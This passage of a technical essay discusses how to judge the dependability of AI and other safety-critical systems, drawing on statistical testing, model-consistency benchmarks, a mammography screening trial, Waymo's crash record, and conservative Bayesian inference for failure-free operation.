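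Engineers have also tried to get round the problem by having separate teams write several versions of a program and combining their outputs by vote. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But it is hard to show that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. Independence would imply a joint failure about once in ten billion hours. If the true rate were once in ten million hours, a thousand times worse, testers would most likely not see a joint failure even if they ran the system for a century.

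In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult, so an input that makes one team's program fail is more likely to make another's fail too.

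Testing is still practical for some critical systems despite these limits, because the time required depends on how often the system has to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that a flight controller with ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing to meet their target. A system with one input a month would need 16 days, if engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second. A reactor shutdown system that faces an emergency once every several years is therefore a good candidate for statistical testing, if the simulated emergencies are realistic and don't take too long to run.

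### Average performance and dependability

A model that answers 97 per cent of questions correctly has a good average, but someone who plans to use it unsupervised needs to know whether it will succeed every time on the tasks they give it. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured both for 18 AI models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The exam has 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues put every question to every model six times, then used the results to calculate how often a model would give sixteen correct answers in a row, four to each question in a family. The top five models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but would get all sixteen answers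 right in only 86 per cent of families on average.

Errors scattered at random would have produced a much bigger drop. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8 per cent on single tries, so with random errors it would have answered about 70 per cent of questions correctly on all 16 tries (0.978¹⁶). It scored 92 per cent, because most of its errors were on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Averaged over all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model never answered correctly, and half from questions that it answered correctly on only some tries.

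Very different systems can therefore have the same average. An owner who knows that a model always fails at a certain task can avoid giving it that task. Occasional failures are harder to plan for, because the model may fail at a task it has done well before. Success on one question is also weak evidence of success on similar ones. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. That variant produced 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three questions together produced only 11.

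Even a perfect score on a family, meaning sixteen trials without a failure, would support only the claim that the failure probability is below 17 per cent, and only if the trials were independent.

Kelly and colleagues deliberately kept only questions that at least one of a panel of mostly older models had failed. The exam therefore does not match any normal operational profile, and the 86 per cent does not estimate how often these models succeed in everyday use. The figure also cannot settle whether people are more dependable than the best models. People scored 90.8 per cent on the original questions, but they had one try each, without calculators, and were not given the variants.

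### A randomised trial of AI in breast screening

A hospital needs to know what happens when its staff use a model, but an exam only tests the model by itself. Radiologists might ignore good advice from the model, or stop looking carefully because they expect it to catch what they miss.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that split 105,934 women in Sweden's screening programme at random into two groups. In one group, AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot cancers. In the other, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

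Screening detected 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without it. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because a difference at least this large would occur only 3.1 per cent of the time if AI had no effect (*p* = 0.031). False alarms did not increase, as 98.5 per cent of women without cancer got a negative result in both groups.

Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more isn't necessarily a benefit. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose between rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, or 12 per cent fewer. In groups of about 53,000, that is roughly 82 women against 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything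 from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more.

The trial therefore does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues set out to test the weaker claim that AI would not increase them by 20 per cent or more. The range stops at an 18 per cent increase, so the result narrowly supports that claim.

Randomisation makes it possible to attribute the higher detection rate to AI. If clinics had chosen which women to screen with AI, those women might have been older or had better radiologists. With random assignment, such differences, including ones nobody thought to measure, arise only by chance, and the statistical analysis accounts for chance differences.

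It also let the researchers compare two complete ways of working. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* instead tested an AI system on past mammograms from five screening services. The system found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader, though it would also have recalled more women for further checks. This is good evidence that the software can detect cancers a radiologist missed, but it doesn't show how radiologists would have responded to the software's findings.

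The Swedish result applies to radiologists working with AI in one country's programme in 2021 and 2022. It provides no direct evidence about AI reading mammograms alone, and the comparison would be different in a country where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. The trial could also have missed rare faults. Even if a kind of failure never occurred among the roughly 53,000 women in the AI group, the 3/*n* bound would only put its rate below about 1 in 18,000.

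### Why a short driving test is enough for a person

A human driving test is very small compared with a trial of 100,000 participants. An examiner watches one person drive for a short time, and that person may then drive on any road in the country. *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric (Metrics Episode 4)* (2020) points out that applicants must also prove they are human and at least 16, or whatever the local minimum age is, which people rarely think of as part of the test. Age stands in for judgement, such as becoming more cautious when a situation is hard to predict. Examiners don't test how applicants handle a burst tyre, because people with basic skills and some maturity usually respond reasonably.

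The examiner thus extrapolates from a few manoeuvres to all of driving, which is justified by long experience of people. Koopman and Wagner add that learners have had supervised instruction and that drivers must carry insurance. They see no way to show by testing alone that a machine has judgement comparable to a person's.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a licensing test for autonomous vehicles, with 14 scenarios such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing the road. They ran Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, through the test in simulation, and it passed six of the scenarios. It avoided the pedestrian in all 50 cases at a crosswalk, but hit the pedestrian in 26 of 33 cases away from one. An examiner who saw a person stop reliably at crosswalks would probably assume that they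 also brake for pedestrians elsewhere, but that assumption would have been wrong for this system.

Intuitions about difficulty can mislead examiners too. Kelly and colleagues found that the types of question hardest for people tended to be the easiest for AI models. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects, which was one of the models' weakest areas.

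Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla running its Full Self-Driving software on a test track, and it passed all ten cases. Ten passes would support the claim that the failure probability is below 26 per cent, but only if the cases were a random sample of real driving. They weren't meant to be, since the researchers only wanted to show that the method works on real cars.

They used a different test to estimate a crash rate. The system drives laps through simulated traffic in which other road users behave dangerously much more often than in real life, and the calculation corrects for this. For example, if a dangerous manoeuvre is 1,000 times as common in the simulation, a crash that results from it counts as a thousandth of a crash. After about 3,500 laps, they estimated that Autoware would crash three times per thousand miles, about 1,000 times as often as human drivers.

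This greatly reduces the mileage needed to study rare crashes, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the simulation. Liu and colleagues checked that their simulated human drivers crash about as often as real ones in Michigan (2.93 against 3.00 times per million miles), but they had no real data to compare with the simulated traffic's density, speeds or waiting times. Modest errors in the simulation wouldn't change the verdict on a system as poor as Autoware, but they could for a system that crashes about as often as human drivers.

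### What a formal proof adds

A formal proof shows mathematically that a precise description of a system has some property in every situation the description allows. For example, a car travelling at speed *v* that slows at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. At 15 metres per second, slowing by 6 metres per second every second, it needs just under 19 metres. Engineers could prove that their controller always starts braking early enough, for every speed and distance, which no number of test drives could show.

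A NASA page curated by Butler argues that developers of life-critical systems must use formal methods because nobody can measure a failure rate of one in a billion. But Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal proofs are feasible only if engineers design the system with proof in mind.

The braking proof assumes that the car can slow down at a given rate. If a wet road halves that rate, the car needs 37.5 metres to stop and hits the obstacle, even though the proof contains no mistake. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, not to the product in the real world. Bridge builders allow for such gaps by adding extra strength, but software has no clear equivalent. Bloomfield and Rushby say that stating the assumptions about the environment is often the most difficult and error-prone part of the engineering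 effort.

The specification may also be wrong. A car that never hits anything in front of it could still brake so hard that the car behind runs into it, or stop on a trolley track. A proof can establish two of Rushby's four claims, that the specification meets the requirements and that the software meets the specification, but not that the requirements are what people want or that the assumptions about the world are accurate.

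Proofs can also contain errors, though Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to reduce them. Computer checking has done much to reduce them, and it now works for very difficult mathematics. Kelly and colleagues cite a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis from November 2026. But checking every step of a proof about braking doesn't confirm its assumptions about road conditions, such as whether the road is wet.

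Machine learning systems often have no precise specification to check against, because nobody can write down exactly which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian. Engineers may be able to prove that a car brakes whenever its software detects a pedestrian, but they still need tests to find out how often the software fails to detect one.

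## The safety record of systems in service

Once people use a system, they can count how often it fails in situations nobody chose as tests. Driverless cars are the largest AI example. Ten years ago, collecting enough miles to judge their safety seemed nearly impossible.

### How many miles would be enough

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate is no worse than that of human drivers. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. For a fleet with no deaths at all, the answer follows from the 3/*n* bound in one line:

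*n* ≈ 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Google's fleet, from which Waymo grew, had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

Stronger claims need far more driving. If a fleet's true death rate were 20 per cent below the human one, the fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating the improvement at 95 per cent confidence. The same hundred cars would take about 500 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing the cars.

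The human death rate also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock put it at 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. By 2024 it was 1.20, according to *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. At the 2024 rate, 250 million miles without a death would be enough. Scanlon and colleagues also object to using deaths as the unit, because if two cars collide and one person dies, national statistics record one death even though two cars have had a fatal crash. A benchmark for a single fleet should count both cars, which in this example would double the human rate and halve the mileage needed.

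By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million. The record still doesn't support a claim about deaths, because that distance would be enough only if nobody died. After a single death, the upper limit would be 4.7/*n*, or about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, which is well above the national rate. The national rate is also a poor comparison for a taxi fleet that works in a few cities. Waymo says on its safety data page that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report deaths separately.

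A simulation tested Waymo's software on fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence, but it comes from a test rather than from the software's record in service.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, makes a different objection, that Kalra and Paddock ignore any confidence a developer had justified before the driving began.

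### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

Injuries are common enough to count. Waymo's data release of September 2026 compares its cars with human drivers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo's crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
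| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals account for random variation in the number of Waymo's crashes but not for uncertainty in the human rate.

The reduction in serious crashes is more striking, but the figure depends on three events. Waymo's researchers use police reports to decide which crashes were serious, and mark a case "unknown" if they cannot get the report before publication. If three of the unknown cases were serious, the reduction would fall from 95 to 90 per cent.

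In its announcement of the release, Waymo (2026) describes the difference of 841 injury crashes as crashes prevented. That is right only if average human drivers would otherwise have driven the same miles, but some passengers might have taken a bus or stayed at home.

### Building the human benchmark

The human crash rate is an estimate. Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official mileage figures for the counties where the cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, where Waymo has still driven few miles. Then they give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

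This weighting matters because dense districts have more crashes. Scanlon and colleagues describe a driverless service in San Francisco that drove a larger share of its miles in busier areas after its commercial launch. The human crash rate for its new mix of streets was more than 30 per cent above the county average, so a comparison with the county average would have made the cars look worse than they were. Crash rates are also generally higher late at night, but the researchers can't adjust for time of day because the official mileage data are annual averages.

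Unreported crashes are a larger problem. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, estimates that police never hear about 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes. Waymo has to report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury, so its researchers raise the human injury rate to include the missing crashes. The correction is reasonable, but it is based on a national estimate and may be wrong for particular cities. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The figures for airbags and serious injuries are not corrected in this way, so they probably slightly understate Waymo's advantage.

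The researchers must also decide which crashes to count. They leave out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, and those in which it was legally parked, because police data omit the same kinds of crashes for human-driven cars. If a Waymo stopped suddenly and two other cars collided while avoiding it, the comparison would omit the crash. It would also omit the crash if a human driver had stopped suddenly, but nobody knows whether Waymos and human drivers set off such crashes equally often.

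Confusing crashes with crashed vehicles can also easily make a system look worse than it is. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing Waymo's rate of crashed vehicles with the first figure would make its cars look about 1.8 times as bad, relative to the national average, as they should.

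Doubts about the benchmark are good reasons to distrust the exact percentage, but weak reasons to think that Waymo's cars are in as many injury crashes as human drivers in these places. Suppose that police heard about every human injury crash, and that the adjustment for location had inflated the human rate by 30 per cent in every city. The expected number of injury crashes would drop from 1,024 to about 536, and Waymo's 183 would still be 66 per cent fewer. The human rate would have to be more than five times too high to remove the difference entirely.

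### Which humans to compare with

The human benchmark includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people in old cars. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a human-driven taxi might prefer a comparison with professional drivers. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect on existing traffic, and that no public data give taxi drivers' crashes and mileage across the range of outcomes it studies.

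Such comparisons can also go wrong if the human crash rate is too high, because that makes any driverless car look better. Cruise, a rival driverless taxi company, compared its first million miles with 5.6 million miles of human ride-hailing in San Francisco. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, criticised the study behind the human figure of one crash per 15,414 miles. Its researchers had high confidence in the rate they found for a small part of the city, but used a different, higher rate for the whole city.

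There is better evidence on how Waymo's cars compare with newer human-driven cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare liability claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general, and 90 per cent fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the human-driven cars explains little of the difference. Liability claims also depend partly on who was at fault, whereas Waymo's crash counts include crashes regardless of fault.

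Another objection is that Waymo's cars sometimes drive with nobody inside to injure. Waymo answers that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with airbag deployment are down by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer, since empty seats could not have reduced airbag deployments.

### Checking a company's own analysis

Waymo's employees choose the method, apply it and publish the result. They have made their work easier to check than most companies would, by releasing mileage by area and a list of crashes that anyone can match to the federal reports. Peer-reviewed journals have published the methods, although Waymo's staff wrote the papers. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, so outsiders still depend on Waymo for the mileage they need to calculate its crash rates.

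*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of automated driving systems (ADS), avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data. If Waymo overstated its miles, every crash rate would fall by the same proportion, but intersection crashes' share of the total wouldn't change. The study covers all companies that file federal reports. Its results are consistent with Waymo's finding that intersection crashes have fallen especially sharply, but they can't confirm that crashes are rarer overall.

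Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that a growing record creates more opportunities for bias, because a company with many possible comparisons could wait until one became statistically significant and publish only that one. They recommend publishing the benchmarks before the miles accumulate and giving independent researchers the data.

Some safety advocates think the data are incomplete, as the journalist Andrew Hawkins reported when Waymo published an earlier release. Crash data leave out other kinds of harm. When a Waymo blocks an ambulance, as one did in Austin, the incident is counted only if there is a collision. Asked a similar question, Waymo said its figures include any crash in which another vehicle hits a Waymo stopped in the road. The figures still leave out delays to the patient's care.

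### One record for many versions

Waymo's safety record over 271 million miles is an average across many software releases and five metropolitan areas with different traffic, and the company keeps changing both the software and the vehicles. Scanlon and colleagues say that an "all time" record does not necessarily describe the version now on the road.

If an update doubled the injury crash rate over the latest 10 million miles (about two and a half weeks of driving at Waymo's recent pace), it would cause about seven extra injury crashes. The rate for the whole record would rise only from 0.67 to 0.70 per million miles, and the headline reduction would barely change.

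Waymo gives two reasons for combining the versions. Dividing the miles leaves too few crashes in each part for firm conclusions, and recent driving makes up much of the total anyway. Both are true, and more than a third of the miles came after Waymo's release at 170 million miles. But the shorter, more relevant record supports a weaker claim. Waymo's published figures for the period to March 2026 imply three serious crashes over 221 million miles, against about 50 expected. Three months later the count was still three, against 58 expected. The cars therefore seem to have had no serious crashes in the latest 50 million miles, when human drivers would have had about eight. By the reasoning behind the 3/*n* bound, that supports a reduction of at least about 60 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the whole record. The newest cases are also the most likely to lack a police report.

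Researchers could analyse each version separately, but they would have to decide how large a change makes a new version, and many versions might never drive enough miles for a reliable estimate. Scanlon and colleagues also suggest using a rolling window of a fixed amount of recent driving, or counting all the miles but giving the latest ones more weight. Both methods would reveal a deterioration sooner, but they would still mix versions, so a claim about today's fleet would still be an extrapolation from earlier versions, though a smaller one.

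The combined record is better evidence about Waymo's process for approving releases. Before each release, the company checks the new software and hardware against acceptance criteria, and it says it uses this process, not the crash comparison, to judge whether the cars are safe enough. If many different releases passed the checks and then had few crashes, that is a reason to expect few crashes from the next release that passes. It is a weaker reason if the next release differs greatly from the earlier ones or if the company has relaxed its checks.

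Waymo's safety record also reflects help from remote employees, whom a car can contact for information in an unusual situation. A low crash rate might not last if Waymo expanded its fleet faster than it trained employees.

### Finding hazards and their causes

Service exposes a system to people who behave in ways its designers did not plan for. Some early airbags, for example, endangered people who sat in the wrong position, and manufacturers later changed the designs. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that airbags had caused 320 deaths in the United States by the start of 2009, and that frontal airbags saved about 50,000 lives between 1975 and 2017. The overall benefit was large, but engineers could not have learned from an average which occupants were at risk, so they had to look at the individual deaths.

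Waymo's driverless cars travel more than four million miles a week and regularly encounter pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles and drivers who run red lights. A test team could stage these events but would have to guess how often they happen and in what combinations. In service, they occur at their real frequency, which removes one of the main doubts about test results.

A crash count is much less informative about causes. IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, mentions a Waymo that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. In the record, this is one injury crash among 183. Federal investigators opened an inquiry because they cannot determine from the count whether the car should have slowed earlier, or whether the same thing could happen at a higher speed.

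Waymo's breakdown by type of crash shows a smaller reduction in front-to-rear crashes than in crashes at intersections. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 that human drivers would have had. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes against 169 expected, a reduction of only 48 per cent. Inattentive drivers may be hitting Waymos from behind, which better software could do little to prevent. Or the cars may be braking when other drivers don't expect it, which engineers could fix. Waymo's staff can check the sensor recordings of each crash, but the federal reports available to outsiders often contain too little detail to settle the question.

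## Combining prior knowledge with a failure-free record

Suppose a driverless truck has made 1,000 trips around a mine without a mishap, and its owner wants to know how likely it is to make 1,000 more without one. The 3/*n* bound is little help because it only puts the chance of a mishap below about 0.3 per cent per trip, and at that rate the truck would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one mishap in the next 1,000 trips.

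Bayesian statistics can answer the owner's question directly, but it needs a prior, which here means how likely each possible failure probability seemed before the trips began. An owner who claims to know nothing might use a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* clean trips, the chance of *m* more is then

∫(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ d*p* / ∫(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

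where both integrals run from 0 to 1. After 1,000 clean trips, the truck has only about an even chance of 1,000 more, as Littlewood and Strigini found for hours of running time, and a 9 per cent chance of 10,000 more.

A uniform prior is very pessimistic about a well-engineered truck, even though it looks neutral. It gives only a 0.1% probability that the truck fails less than once in 1,000 trips. The owner probably has good reasons to expect better. But hardly anyone could defend a full probability distribution for *p*, and when the record contains no failures, the answer depends heavily on that distribution.

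### The worst prior that fits

*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires the assessor to state only the part of the prior that they can defend. Of all the priors consistent with that part, the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim.

In the simplest version, from Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, the assessor states a single number *c*, the probability that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. A system without such a fault never fails. A faulty one fails with some probability *p* per trial, about which the assessor says nothing. After *n* clean trials, the chance of *m* more is

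[*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

The denominator is the chance of the clean record so far, and the numerator is the chance of that record followed by *m* more clean trials. The assessor uses the value of *p* that makes this ratio smallest.

For the truck, with *c* = 0.9, the results for several values of *p* are:

| A faulty truck fails once in | Chance that a faulty truck survives the first 1,000 trips | Chance that this truck is faulty, given its clean record | Chance that this truck has a mishap in the next 1,000 trips |
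|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 trips | 99.9% | 10.0% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 trips | 90.5% | 9.1% | 0.9% |
| 1,390 trips | 48.7% | 5.1% | 2.6% |
| 100 trips | 0.004% | 0.0005% | 0.0005% |

After 1,000 trips without a failure, the worst fault the system could still have is one rare enough to have stayed hidden but common enough to cause a failure in the next 1,000. A fault that causes a failure once in 100 trips would matter a great deal, but it would almost certainly have caused one already. The clean record is almost no evidence against a fault that causes a failure only once in a million trips, but such a fault is very unlikely to cause one in the next 1,000.

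When *m* = *n* and *c* = 0.9, the formula becomes (9 + *u*²)/(9 + *u*), where *u* = (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This is smallest when *u* = √90 − 9, or about 0.487, so the worst *p* is about 0.72/*n*. The chance of another *n* clean trials is therefore at least 0.974. For a future ten times as long as the record, the chance is at least 0.927, and the worst *p* falls to about 0.25/*n* because a rarer fault has more time to appear.

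These figures are much higher than the 50 and 9 per cent that the uniform prior gave, but most of the improvement comes from *c*. Even without any record, the assessor could claim a 90 per cent chance of no mishap, however long the truck ran. A thousand clean trips raise that to 97.4 per cent for the next 1,000 trips and to 92.7 per cent for the next 10,000. The figure falls towards 90 per cent as the number of future trips grows.

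Assuming only part of a prior can greatly increase the number of failure-free trials needed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how many such trials would justify 99 per cent confidence that the next 46 will also be failure-free. With a uniform prior, 4,602 are needed. They then keep only two facts from that prior, the probability that the failure probability *p* is below one in a million and the probability that it is below one in 10,000, and take the worst prior that fits both. The number needed rises to 46,861. Assuming the full uniform prior had therefore reduced the requirement by about 42,000 trials, though nobody had given any evidence for its shape.

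### Fewer miles for driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles without a death uses no prior knowledge. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) instead supposes that an assessor is already 90 per cent confident that the cars are at least 100 times safer than human drivers. The cars would then need only 69 million miles without a death for 95 per cent confidence in the weaker claim that they are no more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo's fleet now covers that distance in about four months.

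The least favourable prior puts the remaining 10 per cent of the probability just above the human death rate, because a car that barely fails the claim is the hardest to tell from a good one. It also assumes that a good car is no safer than the assessor said. If *h* is the human death rate per mile and *g* is the rate 100 times lower, *n* clean miles multiply the odds that the claim is true by about *e*^((*h* − *g*)*n*). The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1, so the record has to multiply the odds by about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. If the assessor starts with only 10 per cent confidence, the record has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

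The saving therefore depends on a very strong belief. If the assessor were 90 per cent confident only that the cars are at least 10 per cent safer than human drivers, the same formula would require about 685 million miles, more than twice Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Under this kind of prior, no mileage could support a claim stricter than the rate the assessor started with. The comparison with Kalra and Paddock's figure is also not exact, because the 95 per cent is the probability that the claim is true only in Zhao and colleagues' analysis.

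Deaths during the test make the conservative method far more demanding. If 43 people die and the developer wants to show that the cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, the classical calculation requires about 5 billion miles and the conservative one 79 billion, even though the assessor again starts with 90 per cent confidence that the cars are 100 times safer. Under the least favourable prior, a good car is now almost perfect, with one death in 10¹⁵ miles. A fleet of such cars would be extraordinarily unlikely to cause 43 deaths, so it takes a huge number of further miles before good cars with very bad luck become a better explanation than bad cars.

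The worst prior thus depends on both the claim and the data. Zhao and colleagues warn that an assessor who reuses the worst prior for one question on another can get an optimistic result while believing it is cautious.

### Releasing a system in stages

A developer usually needs only enough confidence in a system to take the next step, and completing that step without failure is evidence for taking a larger one. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) call this *confidence bootstrapping* and use the formula for *c* to calculate how large each step can be.

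In one of their examples, each test car drives 10,000 kilometres a month. The assessor is 80 per cent confident that the cars would cause at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, which over such short distances is almost as good as having no fault. The operator accepts at most a 10 per cent chance of a mishap in each new period. With *c* = 0.8, the formula keeps the risk within about that limit as long as the new period contains no more than three times as much driving as the clean record so far. The fleet can then grow as follows:

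1. One car drives for a month without a mishap. That permits three more car-months, so three cars drive for the second month.
2. If they have no mishap either, the record is four car-months, which permits twelve more. Nine cars drive for the third month.
3. If that month is clean too, the record is thirteen car-months, which permits 39 more. The nine cars can continue for another 4.3 months.

The 10 per cent limit does not cover the first month, when there is no record yet and the chance of a mishap could be as high as 1 − *c*, or 20 per cent. The risks in later months don't simply add to this, because there is an 80 per cent chance that the cars have practically no fault to reveal. If the assessor is right about *c*, the chance of any mishap during the test is therefore not much above 20 per cent. A faulty design can still crash in a staged test, but its first crash is more likely to happen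 while nine cars are on the road instead of nine thousand, so the operator can withdraw them before many more crashes happen.

A failure-free record justifies a shorter period of future operation if the fleet is growing. Suppose that failure-free operation justifies five times as much future operation, which for 95 per cent confidence requires *c* of about 0.92. A fleet of constant size that ran for a year without failure could then run for five more. If a factory adds cars at a steady rate, however, total driving grows with the square of time, and a failure-free year justifies only √6 − 1, or about 1.45, more years. After five failure-free years, the growing fleet could run for another 7.2 years, but only 5.8 if the factory then doubled its output.

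Aviation may already work this way. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) tries to explain how certification, which mostly consists of examining documents and code, can support a safety requirement about failures in flight. It suggests that the examination justifies a high probability that the software has no serious fault, and that flight tests provide some protection in case it does. About a thousand test flights couldn't justify confidence in the tens of millions of flights that a successful type of airliner will make, but they may justify confidence in the first six months with a small fleet, and those months may justify confidence in the next six. The paper offers this as a theory to test and proposes asking certifiers whether they find it plausible.

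The abstract of *SCSC Talk* (2022), a lecture to safety engineers, makes the main objection to bootstrapping, that it exposes other road users to undue risk. The lecturer says phased software updates have the same problem. The slides *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022) conclude that "safety testing" without a driver in the car is itself unsafe. The lecturer would instead bootstrap on the safety case, so that expansion would not depend simply on how much driving had gone well.

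The formula does not answer this objection, because it takes the acceptable risk as given. A 10 per cent chance of a mishap might be more acceptable to the operator of a closed mine than to a pedestrian who never agreed to take part. If a regulator set a limit of 1 per cent, an operator would need *c* of about 0.98 to extend the driving to three times the clean record. For most new driverless cars, nobody could justify that much confidence before the trial.

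### Records that leave out the type of failure

The conservative method protects against unjustified assumptions about the prior, but it can still give an optimistic answer if the record leaves out something important. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows this for a monitor that checks a driverless car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger (a false alarm) or by missing a real danger. Many logs record that a failure occurred but not which kind.

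The missing detail makes no difference while there are no failures. Salako and Muhammad then suppose that the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions, and ask how many more correct decisions it needs before the assessor's confidence returns to 95 per cent. It needs roughly 10 billion if the log omits the type of failure, and roughly 10 trillion if the log includes it. With 1,000 cars each making ten such decisions a second, that would take about 12 days in the first case and 32 years in the second.

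An assessor with a more detailed log needs more evidence because a monitor can meet its overall target while making almost only one kind of error. Suppose the failure was a missed danger. Under the least favourable prior consistent with the assessor's beliefs, nearly all of a good monitor's errors would be false alarms, and it would almost never miss a danger. The failure is then strong evidence that the monitor isn't a good one. An assessor who knows only that a failure occurred cannot draw this conclusion, because a good monitor does fail occasionally.

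Even this requires the assessor to be able to say that neither kind of error can be rarer than one in 10¹⁵. An assessor who can say this only about the two kinds combined loses all confidence after one failure, and no number of correct decisions will restore it.

Using the worst prior with a log that doesn't record failure types is therefore not always cautious. Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest. With two failures, for example, the assessor would consider two false alarms, two missed dangers, and one of each. Logging the type of each failure would be better, but this can be hard for a monitor. If the car brakes and nothing happens, someone has to work out what would have happened if it hadn't braked.

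### Where the prior confidence comes from

All these calculations need an initial probability from somewhere, and the results are very sensitive to it. For the simplest version of the method, the lowest chance of further clean trials is:

| Prior confidence *c* | As many trials again | Ten times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| 0.99 | 99.7% | 99.3% |

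Zhao and colleagues would start with the fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks and turned out, after long use, to have no safety fault. They would then reduce this figure somewhat in case the data are misleading. Rushby and colleagues suggest either counting certified systems that have never failed in service, or asking certifiers how many out of 100 such systems they would expect to fail eventually. However, a system with no recorded failure may still contain a rare fault, and the certifiers' estimate is only as good as their knowledge of such designs.

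Costly verification has also missed serious faults. Bishop and colleagues mention the early Space Shuttle software, which had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 rocket, whose control system was certain to destroy it. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), the same three researchers cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how wrong an assessment made before operation can be. Such cases make 0.99 hard to defend as the value of *c* for a complex new system, though they don't establish the right value.

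### Whether a trained network can be free of faults

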